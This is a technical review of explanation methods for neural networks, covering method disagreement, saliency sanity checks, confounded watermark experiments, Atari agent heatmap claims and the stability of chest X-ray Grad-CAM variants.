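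On both tabular datasets, the explanation methods disagreed about as much for the neural network as for the logistic regression, or more. Krishna and colleagues think that complex models may be harder to approximate with simple ones. The network was also no more accurate. On COMPAS, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 75% for the logistic regression.

For text, where the features are words, Krishna and colleagues compared each method's top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, which is very low, though random rankings of 44 words would score only about 0.02. The gradient and Gradient × Input had a feature agreement of 0.61, well above the 0.25 expected by chance. But they disagreed consistently on COMPAS, so two methods that agree on one kind of data may not agree on another.

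Krishna and colleagues also tried less strict measures, including one that gives partial credit when a feature has nearly the same rank in both explanations. The explanations still disagreed, though slightly less.

### Results for images

On ImageNet, pairs of methods had either very high agreement or almost none. LIME and KernelSHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95, a rank agreement of 0.85 and a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001, and the other pairs of gradient methods also disagreed strongly.

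The two comparisons used different features, so we can't conclude from these numbers that perturbation methods are more consistent than gradient methods. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole segments of the image, taken from existing outlines of objects, while the gradient methods scored single pixels. A photograph has far fewer segments than pixels, so LIME and KernelSHAP had far fewer features to rank. They are also similar methods, since both remove features and fit a linear function to the outputs. But they agreed less on tables and text, so their similarity alone can't explain their high agreement on images.

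The near-zero correlation is also hard to interpret because rank correlation doesn't account for where the pixels are. A high score that moves to the next pixel has the same effect as one that moves across the photograph. Comparing each map's total score within each segment would be more relevant to a finding such as "the network relies on the dog's face". The experiment didn't include this comparison or Grad-CAM.

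### How people choose between explanations

For the survey, Krishna and colleagues selected pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network that strongly disagreed and showed them to 25 people from universities and companies. The participants judged that 68% of the pairs mostly or completely disagreed. When they noticed any disagreement, they could choose one explanation or answer "it depends", and they answered "it depends" in 38% of cases. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the conflicts that involved it, and Gradient × Input in 7.0% of the conflicts that involved it.

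About a third of the reasons participants gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. In a further 23%, participants said that LIME and SHAP suit tables better. None of these reasons involves testing the explanation against the network. Relying on intuition is particularly risky because a faithful explanation of a flawed network should look wrong. One participant noted that Gradient × Input gave weight only to age and race. This could be a sign of bias in the data, which would be a reason to investigate the network rather than reject the explanation.

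The 14 people who had encountered conflicts in their own work also described how they resolved them. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as using their favourite method or the one with the best documentation. Five had no clear way of resolving them, and two used some other measure, such as faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% used ad hoc rules or were uncertain, which is 12 of the 14 people.

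### Rankings within a case and scores across cases

Koenen and Wright repeated the COMPAS comparison with methods designed for neural networks and found the same disagreement in the rankings. But when they took one feature at a time and correlated its scores from two methods across all the defendants, the methods that don't rely on plain gradients agreed closely.

Both results can be true because a change of baseline can shift all of a feature's scores by the same amount. In their simulated formula, $X_1$ and $X_2$ average 0 and 2. For a case with $X_1=1$ and $X_2=2.5$, and a network that has learned the formula perfectly, Integrated Gradients gives these features scores of 1 and 2.5 with a baseline of zeros, but 1 and 0.5 with the average case as baseline. With the average baseline, a bar chart of the scores would show $X_1$ as more important than $X_2$. But the two scores for $X_2$ differ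 by exactly 2 in every case, so they correlate perfectly across cases.

Koenen and Wright tested how well the scores track real effects by training networks on simulated data with 12 features whose effects they knew, repeating each setting 200 times. When they rescaled the continuous features to average zero, most methods' scores correlated closely with the true effects, although methods that use the gradient only at the input did worse on non-linear effects. Without rescaling, methods with a baseline of zeros became less accurate and less stable, and using the average as the baseline largely corrected this. In every setting, the plain gradient failed to track the true effects. But when only half of 20 features affected the outcome, it separated relevant from irrelevant features almost perfectly for linear effects and categories.

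These simulations support Koenen and Wright's view that the disagreement comes mainly from different baselines, but only for data in which each feature has a separate effect. They didn't include correlated or interacting features. The inputs of OR and AND interact, and for those two functions occlusion and Integrated Gradients differ even with the same baseline. Nobody knows the true effects in the COMPAS network, so baselines may explain less of the disagreement there.

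Their comparison still helps in deciding which findings to trust. A finding that the number of earlier crimes counted for more with one defendant than with another has a fair chance of holding across methods. The chance is much smaller for a finding that it was the most important feature for a particular defendant. Unfortunately, most of the data scientists interviewed relied on findings about which feature mattered most for a single prediction.

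### One method with five kinds of replacement

Disagreement can also arise within a single method. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) applied a form of occlusion to one network and varied the size and shape of the patches and what replaced them. They trained and tested the network on about 450 satellite radar images from eleven floods to label each pixel as water or background.

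They scored a patch $P$ by its effect on the rest of the predicted water:

$$r_P=\frac{1}{|W_P|}\sum_{i\in W_P}\big(p_i(x)-p_i(x\text{ with }P\text{ replaced})\big)$$

Here $W_P$ contains the pixels outside $P$ that the network originally labelled as water, and $p_i$ is the probability of water at pixel $i$. A positive score means replacing the patch makes the network less confident about water elsewhere, so the patch supports the prediction. A negative score means the patch counts against the prediction.

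| Replacement for the patch | Typical map |
|---|---|
| Lowest value in the image | Mostly positive scores, higher for background than for water |
| Average background value | Positive for water in some scenes and negative in others |
| One value drawn from the patch's surroundings | Similar to the average background value |
| A patch from another image | Similar to the average background value |
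| The patch's own pixels in random order | Highest scores along the water's edge |

The clearest conflict was in a group of scenes with a lot of water, mainly wide rivers. When Schlegel and Hänsch replaced patches with the average background value, water supported the prediction and background counted against it. When they shuffled the pixels within each patch, both signs reversed. They had formed the groups partly from the maps made with the background average, which helps explain why the signs were consistent within a group for that replacement, but not why shuffling reversed them.

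The two maps can both be right about the network. Replacing a patch of river with the background average makes it resemble land, while shuffling the patch keeps its radar values and destroys only their arrangement. The network's confidence in the rest of the river can fall after one change and rise after the other. It is therefore wrong to say in general that water supports the prediction, because that depends on how the patch is replaced.

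The lowest value causes a different problem because it makes a patch of land look like water, which is usually dark on radar. The network may be reacting to the dark patch rather than to the loss of the land, which would explain why the background got such high scores.

Three of the five replacements gave similar maps. Schlegel and Hänsch attribute this to the fact that most of the data are background, so a value from the surroundings or a patch from another image is usually background as well. Because the three replacements insert much the same content, their agreement adds little evidence.

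The size and shape of the patches also affected the scores. Schlegel and Hänsch used squares 8, 32 and 128 pixels wide, as well as irregular segments that follow the structures in the image. Larger patches got larger scores, since replacing more of the image changes the output more. A large square over a narrow river also covers land on both sides, so its score mixes the effects of water and land. A segment that follows the river can give the same water quite a different score.

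Schlegel and Hänsch then used a deletion test to see which maps were faithful. They first tried replacing pixels with random noise, but the network labelled the noise as water. So they replaced water with the average background value, and background with the average water value. They scored the result with the Dice score, which is 1 when the predicted water matches the hand-drawn labels exactly. For the scenes with wide rivers, the map made with the background average did well, as the score fell to about 0.3 after they deleted the top 30% of the image. With the map made from the lowest value, the score stayed fairly stable until they had deleted about 70%.

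Schlegel and Hänsch conclude that maps that rank water above background match the network's behaviour better. This may be right, but the test favours such maps. Replacing water with typical background values is very likely to reduce the amount of water the network predicts, so a map that marked all the predicted water would probably do well too. The test also deletes water in the same way as the occlusion that produced the better map. Schlegel and Hänsch warn that some maps made by shuffling may score well by coincidence. In scenes with small pieces of water, shuffling mixes water and land within a patch. The patch gets a high score because the edges are gone, and the deletion test then counts the high rank of water as a success.

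### Training a network so that its explanations agree

Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tried to make common explanation methods agree more often by training the networks differently instead of changing the methods. In the conclusion of their paper, also online as *Can PEAR Make Deep Learning Easier to Trust?*, they argue that conflicting explanations harm users and describe their gains in agreement as modest.

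Whether such agreement is evidence of anything depends on how the network achieves it. All four functions in the table equal 0 at (0,0) and 1 at (1,1). If training rewards agreement between the gradient and Integrated Gradients at (1,1), with a baseline of (0,0), the OR function fails because the gradient gives each input 0 and Integrated Gradients gives each 0.5. The other three functions pass.

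| Function | Output with one input present | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1,x_1+x_2)$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)+\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)^2$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)-\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)^2$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If training turns OR into $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)$, the network becomes simpler and all the methods describe it well. This could help someone who intends to use the new network. But the agreement is not evidence about the original network, in which either input alone was enough.

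Training could also produce either of the last two functions, one of which still needs only one input, like OR, while the other needs both, like AND. The gradient and Integrated Gradients agree perfectly on each of them. This is because the two methods measure slopes only at points where the two inputs are equal, and the squared term is zero and flat there. So even for the new network, agreement between the methods used in training doesn't show whether one input is enough. Occlusion, which wasn't used in training, distinguishes all three.

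## Heatmaps tested by changing the network, the image or the game

Two methods can agree perfectly on a small function without determining what the function does. To find out whether heatmaps of real networks have the same problem, researchers need cases where they already know how a faithful map should change. They can create such cases by changing, for example, the network's weights, the image, or the state of a video game the network is playing.

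### Randomising the weights

If a saliency method gives much the same map for a network with random weights as for a trained one, that map can't show what the trained network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, with random numbers in 17 steps, from the layers nearest the output to those nearest the input, and compared the new maps with the originals after each step. They also randomised single layers while keeping the rest intact, and repeated the tests on small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on pictures of clothing.

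The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, but the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed, even when every weight was random. People had rated VGG-16 more reliable than AlexNet using maps from these same two methods. If neither method depends much on what a network has learned, those ratings may have reflected differences between the two architectures.

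Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input gave mixed results when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's layers. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and the sizes of the scores still correlated with the originals. But when the signs were included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline survives partly because both methods, with a black baseline, multiply a slope by the input, so in a picture of a digit on a black background only the digit can show up. Someone who looks only at where the scores are large could mistake a random network's map for a genuine one.

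The result also depended on the similarity measure. On the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps patch by patch, the Grad-CAM maps of Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two guided methods. Adebayo and colleagues still count Grad-CAM as passing.

In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until their outputs matched the shuffled labels for more than 95% of these images. A network can do this only by memorising the labels, and it does no better than chance on new images. The gradient maps again changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more fragmented. Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input changed mainly in sign. Guided backpropagation changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so its map would have looked plausible to anyone who didn't know the labels had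 been shuffled.

Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained network. Adebayo and colleagues trace this partly to convolution itself, using a network with one filter. A one-dimensional version shows how it works. The network adds up the outputs of a filter that slides along a row of pixels:

$$f(x)=\sum_i \max(0,\;2x_i-3x_{i+1})$$

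The weights 2 and −3 are arbitrary. In this example, the row of pixels is 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2. Where neighbouring pixels are equal, the weighted sum is negative, so the filter's output and slope are both 0. At the boundary the sum is 2 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 1. The gradient is therefore 2 for the third pixel, −3 for the fourth and 0 for the others. The map marks the edge even though the network is untrained. Other filters of this kind would mark edges from dark to bright instead.

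### Disputes over the randomisation test

A map can also stay the same for a good reason. In MNIST the digit is the only object in the picture, so a correct map of the trained network marks the digit, and a map of an untrained network may well mark it too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task therefore distorts the test. They designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from the map of any network that hasn't learned the task. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. In another, they paired small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of the two determined the label.

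On these tasks, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both marked the relevant object in trained networks, and their maps looked clearly different from those of untrained networks. The evidence is a set of example maps, but these are enough to show that guided backpropagation can respond to training.

Passing the revised test doesn't make the method safe for ordinary photographs. If the method marks a centred bird whether or not the network has learned anything, its map isn't evidence that the network relies on the bird. Yona and Greenfeld conclude only that the test gives no reason to prefer one method to the other, since both pass it.

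Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the randomisation test to rank methods. They compared it with an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing the 30 highest-scoring regions of each with blurred copies and recording the drop in the network's output. Guided backpropagation did worse than the gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients on the randomisation test, but clearly better on the occlusion test. The same was true of several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each unit.

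Part of the explanation is noise. For two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the scores within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero, so their similarity is close to zero as well. A method that returned fresh random numbers every time would thus do extremely well on the randomisation test. Gradients of deep networks are noisy, which gives gradient maps an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

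Randomising from the top also leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a flat stretch of lake, the layers above can't respond to it either, so a faithful map should give the lake a low score before and after. Strong activations in the lower layers also tend to keep their influence. If there are as many strong activations as weak ones and the strong ones are at least five times as large, then by Binder and colleagues' formula, the chance that the weak ones outweigh a positive contribution from the strong ones under random weights is at most about 6%. In ResNet-34, a CNN with shortcuts around its layers, randomising a single layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should hardly change in that case.

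Binder and colleagues accept that a map must change when the network changes. They conclude that the test can show whether a method's maps change at all, but not which of two passing methods is better. This seems right, although their occlusion test also has a weakness. Blurring removes edges and fine texture, so a map that follows edges will pick regions where blurring changes the image most. Running an edge detector through the same test would show how much this matters.

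Hedström et al. (2023) tried to fix the test in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) gave a fuller account. One variant averages maps over many slightly noisy copies of the image to reduce the effect of noise. The other drops the similarity measure and instead randomises the whole network and records how much more complex the map becomes. A method that always returned noise should show no such rise, so this variant fixes the flaw that Binder and colleagues found.

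The repairs don't work for every method. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) applied the original test and both variants to Grad-CAM maps of three CNNs. All the scores were zero or very small, which would make Grad-CAM almost perfect on the study's scale, but the study concludes that these measures aren't suited to Grad-CAM. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), once every layer of a ResNet-50 was random, its output no longer depended on which segments of the image were visible. LIME and KernelSHAP therefore returned blank maps, which the study counted as having no similarity to the originals. This result shows that the two methods respond to the network's output, but it doesn't show how accurate their maps of the trained network are.

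Researchers still use the test, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes it. But *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it only as a complementary diagnostic because of its known shortcomings. That role is reasonable, because failing on a particular kind of image is a reason not to trust a method's maps of such images, but passing is only weak evidence that they can be trusted.

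### Watermarks on cats and dogs

LRP owes part of its reputation to its use on a network that told horses from cars. LRP's heatmap highlighted a photographer's watermark, which turned out to be more common in one class than the other, so it seemed to show that the network was using a shortcut. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked whether the heatmap would have highlighted the watermark anyway.

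They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark appeared in the upper part of 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images, so it was a clue to the class. In the balanced version, it appeared in half of the images of each class, so it did not help identify the class. The third version had no watermarks. For each version, they trained 25 CNNs, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points.

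The confounded networks used the watermark. Clark and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen dog image a higher dog score than a randomly chosen cat image. The confounded networks scored 0.92 on confounded test images but only 0.79 on balanced ones. The balanced networks scored about 0.89 on all three kinds of test image. A heatmap method that shows what a network relies on should therefore give the watermark much more importance in the confounded networks than in the balanced ones.

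Clark and colleagues tested five methods with their default settings: Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (a variant that uses several baselines), two versions of LRP (LRP-ε and LRP-αβ), and Deconvolution, a forerunner of guided backpropagation. They ignored the signs of the scores and divided the average importance inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was typically around 1 for test images without a watermark. It was around 2 for images with one, whichever dataset the network had been trained on.

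The next table shows what share of the variation in this ratio each factor explains. It also shows whether a watermark raised or lowered the ratio after Clark and colleagues inverted the colour encoding so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The last two rows are controls that involve no network.

| Method | Watermark present or absent in the test image | Network confounded or balanced | Effect of the watermark with inverted encoding |
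|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% | Higher |
| Integrated Gradients | 64% | 2% | Lower, except in networks trained without watermarks |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% | Lower |
| LRP-ε | 67% | 3% | Lower |
| LRP-αβ | 54% | 3% | Higher |
| Edge filter | 39% | 0% | Higher |
| Raw pixel values | 51% | 0% | Lower |

With the normal encoding, all five methods marked the watermark as important, and did so almost as strongly for networks to which it was useless. Someone who checked a balanced network's LRP map with Integrated Gradients would have found the same bright watermark and could have wrongly concluded that the network used it to tell dogs from cats.

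The inverted encoding suggests why. It leaves the pictures and the networks' accuracy essentially unchanged, but it mostly reversed the effect of the watermark for Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε. These methods appear to follow the size of the numbers that encode the pixels. This makes sense for Integrated Gradients, because a baseline of zeros is black under the normal encoding and white under the inverted one. A bright watermark is far from black but close to white, so it tends to get less credit under the inverted encoding. Adebayo and colleagues point out that LRP-ε also approximates a product of gradient and input. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ behaved more like the edge filter.

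In a second study, Clark and colleagues changed the brightness of whole images. They used 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, encoded by hue, lightness and saturation so that they could measure how much importance went to the lightness values. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animal images and brightened half of the vehicle images. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. The confounded networks again relied on brightness, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 on confounded images to 0.64 on balanced ones.

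Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brightened images and less in darkened ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. The fifth, Deconvolution, gave lightness more importance in both, but only for the confounded networks, as a faithful method should. This is surprising, because Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work finding that Deconvolution, like guided backpropagation, largely reconstructs the input image. In the watermark study, Deconvolution followed the watermark like the other methods, so its success with lightness does not guarantee success with other kinds of features.

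Clark and colleagues conclude that conspicuous features of the test image influence the maps far more than what the network has learned. The comparison between confounded and balanced networks supports this well. The evidence from networks that had never seen a watermark is harder to interpret. The watermark received the highest importance of all in these networks, but it also lowered their AUROC from 0.90 on clean images to 0.87 on balanced ones, so some of that importance may reflect a real effect on their output.

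The study's conclusion is also limited because it used one type of CNN and did not control for the cats and dogs themselves, which may have received even higher scores in some images. More importantly, it discarded the signs of the scores. In a confounded network the watermark should consistently count towards "dog", whereas in a balanced network it should favour neither class. Signed maps might have separated the two better, just as they separated trained from random networks for Integrated Gradients.

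Every method gave the watermark slightly more importance in confounded networks than in balanced ones, and with so many images this difference was statistically clear. Averaging thousands of maps can therefore show the correct direction of a difference even when a single map is useless for telling whether a network has learned a shortcut.

### Claims about Atari agents

Video games allow a more direct check, because a researcher can change what is happening in the game as well as the pixels. An agent is a network that has learned by trial and reward to choose moves based on the picture on the screen. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them contained a total of 46 claims based on heatmaps. In all 46, the bright areas were taken to show what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only three came with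 further experimental evidence.

Some of the claims are hard to test. For example, one paper claimed that an agent playing Seaquest, a submarine game, had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Claims can be tested when they predict what the agent will do. Three claims came with experiments, two of them by Annasamy and Sycara. Their maps suggested that an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man had memorised positions, so they placed an extra pellet beside its usual route, and the agent didn't collect it. In Space Invaders, the agent favoured shooting from the left end, and it kept doing so, unsuccessfully, after they inverted the enemy formation. The third claim was that an agent playing Seaquest hadn't learned to surface when its oxygen ran low, and further games showed that it died mainly from suffocation. All three claims held up, so heatmaps can at least suggest good hypotheses.

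Atrey and colleagues then ran three tests of their own, using versions of two Atari games in which they could set the position of every object. They made maps with three methods: gradients, blurring of small regions, and masking of whole objects. They chose the hypotheses to test by watching the agents play, so the results don't show what proportion of the 46 claims is false.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a tunnel through the wall of bricks lets the ball reach the top rows. The first hypothesis, put forward in several papers, is that agents aim for these tunnels. The papers based this on heatmaps that light up there. If the hypothesis is right, the bright area should move with the tunnel. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks to the left, the tunnel's saliency score fell, and when they shifted them to the right, it rose. Moving the ball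 and paddle to the left as well didn't restore the original pattern. The heatmaps therefore don't support the claim that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels in general, though it might still aim at a tunnel in one particular place. The test measured how the heatmap changed, not where the agent sent the ball, so it can't show whether the agent or the heatmap method caused the change.

The other two hypotheses concern Amidar, in which the player must cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the maps as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes reduced the agent's rewards, usually because the agent died early, but the score stayed about as bright on the maps.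 Across the four changes, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness on the object-masking maps was only 0.04 to 0.27.

Atrey and colleagues take this as evidence against explaining behaviour from the maps. But the result also confirms the simplest reading of the maps, that the agent used the score, because an agent that ignored the score wouldn't have played worse when it changed. The more ambitious inference, from how bright the score was to how the agent was using it, did fail.

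The third hypothesis was that enemies become brighter as they approach, because the agent has learned to notice nearby threats. Across 1,000 frames of play, the object-masking maps showed no consistent relationship between brightness and distance. With the blurring method, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when nearer, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. But when Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, this pattern almost disappeared. The correlation was −0.13 for one enemy and had no consistent direction for the rest. Here a second heatmap method would have raised doubt about the hypothesis, and moving the enemies resolved most of that doubt. For the score in Amidar, by contrast, all three methods gave similar results, so comparing them would not have revealed that brightness was a poor guide to behaviour.

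Clark and colleagues later added that the important objects in Atari games often contrast sharply with a plain background, so even a method that only picks out conspicuous objects will often mark the right ones.

### Independent and shared errors

A simple model makes clear when a second method helps. Let the score that method $m$ gives to a region be

$$s_m = t + b + e_m$$

where $t$ is the region's true importance to the network, $b$ is an error that all the methods share, such as a preference for bright areas, and $e_m$ is an error peculiar to the method. Comparing two methods on the same network gives

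$$s_1-s_2=e_1-e_2$$

The shared error cancels out, so no comparison of this kind can reveal it. If the three parts vary independently across regions and $e_m$ has the same variance for both methods, the correlation between the methods is

$$r=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(t)+\operatorname{Var}(b)}{\operatorname{Var}(t)+\operatorname{Var}(b)+\operatorname{Var}(e)}$$

Suppose the variances are 9 for $t$, 0 for the shared error $b$ and 1 for the individual error $e$. The correlation is 0.9 because the maps reflect the network. If the variances of $t$ and $b$ are swapped, the correlation is still 0.9, but the maps contain no information about the network. Averaging ten methods would then reduce the variance of the individual errors from 1 to 0.1 but leave the variance of the shared error at 9.

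Comparing one method's heatmaps for two networks, by contrast, cancels $b$ if $b$ depends only on the image, leaving the difference in true importance plus individual errors. Adebayo and colleagues made this comparison with trained and random networks, and Clark and colleagues made it with confounded and balanced ones. The comparison requires a second network for which the correct map is known to differ, and a researcher studying a finished network seldom has one. An edge filter and the raw pixel values are much easier to use as controls. If they mark the same region as the heatmaps, the agreement between the heatmaps may come from the image alone.

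Changing the test conditions can also reveal an error that several methods share. All five methods gave the watermark more importance under the normal colour encoding, but they split into two groups when researchers inverted the encoding. This split showed that the encoding had affected at least some of the heatmaps, which could not be learned from the methods' agreement on the original images.

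## Chest X-ray networks whose ranking depends on the heatmap method

Developers usually build a medical image classifier by taking a network trained on everyday photographs and training it further on scans. Elangovan and Ting ranked three such networks by how little their heatmaps changed during the further training. They did this with two closely related heatmap methods, and a different network ranked first with each.

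### Two stages of training

The three networks, DenseNet201, ResNet50V2 and InceptionV3, are CNNs pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. Elangovan and Ting then trained them to classify chest X-rays as normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 or lung opacity. They trained only the final layer for the first ten epochs (passes through the 11,733 training images) and the whole network for the next ten. They compared the heatmaps from epoch 8 with those from epoch 19, when all three networks had an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of at least 0.995 on 3,354 test images.

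The comparison covers the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. No heatmap in it changed because a network corrected a mistake, but the evidence a network uses could still have changed. Between the two stages, InceptionV3's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.767 to 0.965, while DenseNet201's only rose from 0.935 to 0.941. If InceptionV3 came to rely on other parts of the lungs, a faithful heatmap should have changed too, while a heatmap that didn't depend on the network at all would have looked perfectly stable.

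### LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++

Both methods are variants of Grad-CAM, which adds up the feature maps of one layer after multiplying each by its average gradient. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, objected that this favours features that cover a large area. In their example, three feature maps respond in 15, 4 and 2 of 80 cells, and the gradient is 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM gives the maps weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the parts of the object that only the smaller two detect almost vanish from the heatmap. Grad-CAM++ drops negative gradients and gives each remaining one a coefficient $\alpha$:

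$$w_k=\sum_{i,j}\alpha^k_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right),\qquad M_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

LayerCAM also drops negative gradients, but it doesn't combine the gradients of a feature map into one weight. Each cell keeps its own:

$$M_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right)A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

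Suppose a feature map has two cells, both with activation 2, and their gradients are 3 and −1. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$, Grad-CAM++ gives the map a weight of 1.5, so each cell gets a score of 3. LayerCAM gives the first cell a score of 6 and the second a score of 0.

The coefficients matter less than the Grad-CAM++ paper suggests. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, simplified the formula that most software uses to

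$$\alpha^k_{ij}=\frac{1}{2+\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}$$

They ran VGG-16 on 10,000 photographs and found that the second term in the denominator is usually small, so $\alpha$ stays near ½. Grad-CAM++ then amounts to Grad-CAM without the negative gradients. The main remaining difference is whether the method pools the gradients over a feature map or keeps them separate. This formula contains only first derivatives, although Elangovan and Ting describe Grad-CAM++ as using higher-order gradients and present the two methods as fundamentally different.

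Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) designed LayerCAM to produce maps from several layers, so that finer maps from early layers could sharpen the coarse ones from late layers. Elangovan and Ting used it only near the end of each network, so they lost that advantage.

### Measuring overlap

To compare an early and a late heatmap, Elangovan and Ting scaled each to run from 0 to 1 and kept the area above 0.2. If $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the areas kept at the two stages, their main measure is the intersection over union:

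$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|M_1\cap M_2|}{|M_1\cup M_2|}$$

Here is an invented example with five cells.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early map | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Late map | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Both maps exceed 0.2 in the first four cells, so the overlap is 1, even though the peak moves from cell 1 to cell 4. With a threshold of 0.35, the early map keeps cells 1 and 3, the late map keeps cells 2 and 4, and the overlap is 0. The correlation between the two rows, which needs no threshold, is 0.07.

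A low threshold favours networks with spread-out heatmaps, because larger masks overlap more by chance. Two random masks that each cover a share $p$ of an image have an overlap of about $p/(2-p)$, which is 0.33 when they cover half the image and 0.82 when they cover nine tenths. Elangovan and Ting used a single threshold and don't report how much of the X-ray their masks covered.

### The reversal

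| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

When stability is measured by overlap, InceptionV3 is the most stable network under LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 is under Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 ranks last under both methods.

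The reversal disappears when stability is measured by correlation, which makes ResNet50V2 the most stable network under both methods. DenseNet201 and InceptionV3 still change places, but in the opposite direction from overlap, with DenseNet201 ahead under LayerCAM. Elangovan and Ting also measured how far the centre of the map moved and how much more concentrated or diffuse it became. Both measures give the same order as overlap, so the reversal isn't specific to overlap. But anyone who reports that ResNet50V2 is unstable should name both the measure and the heatmap method.

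The results for each class show where the reversal comes from.

| Class | Share of the total score | DenseNet201, LayerCAM | InceptionV3, LayerCAM | DenseNet201, Grad-CAM++ | InceptionV3, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 53% | 0.617 | 0.775 | 0.615 | 0.688 |
| Normal | 24% | 0.833 | 0.806 | 0.816 | 0.622 |
| COVID-19 | 9% | 0.825 | 0.720 | 0.818 | 0.404 |
| Pneumonia | 9% | 0.711 | 0.774 | 0.677 | 0.606 |
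| Lung opacity | 6% | 0.695 | 0.767 | 0.691 | 0.725 |

The same network leads under both methods in every class except pneumonia, one of the five, where the order reverses. The overall order changes mainly because the leads change in size. Under Grad-CAM++, InceptionV3 falls far behind on normal and COVID-19 images, and its lead on tuberculosis shrinks. A hospital that screens only for tuberculosis would find InceptionV3 more stable with either method.

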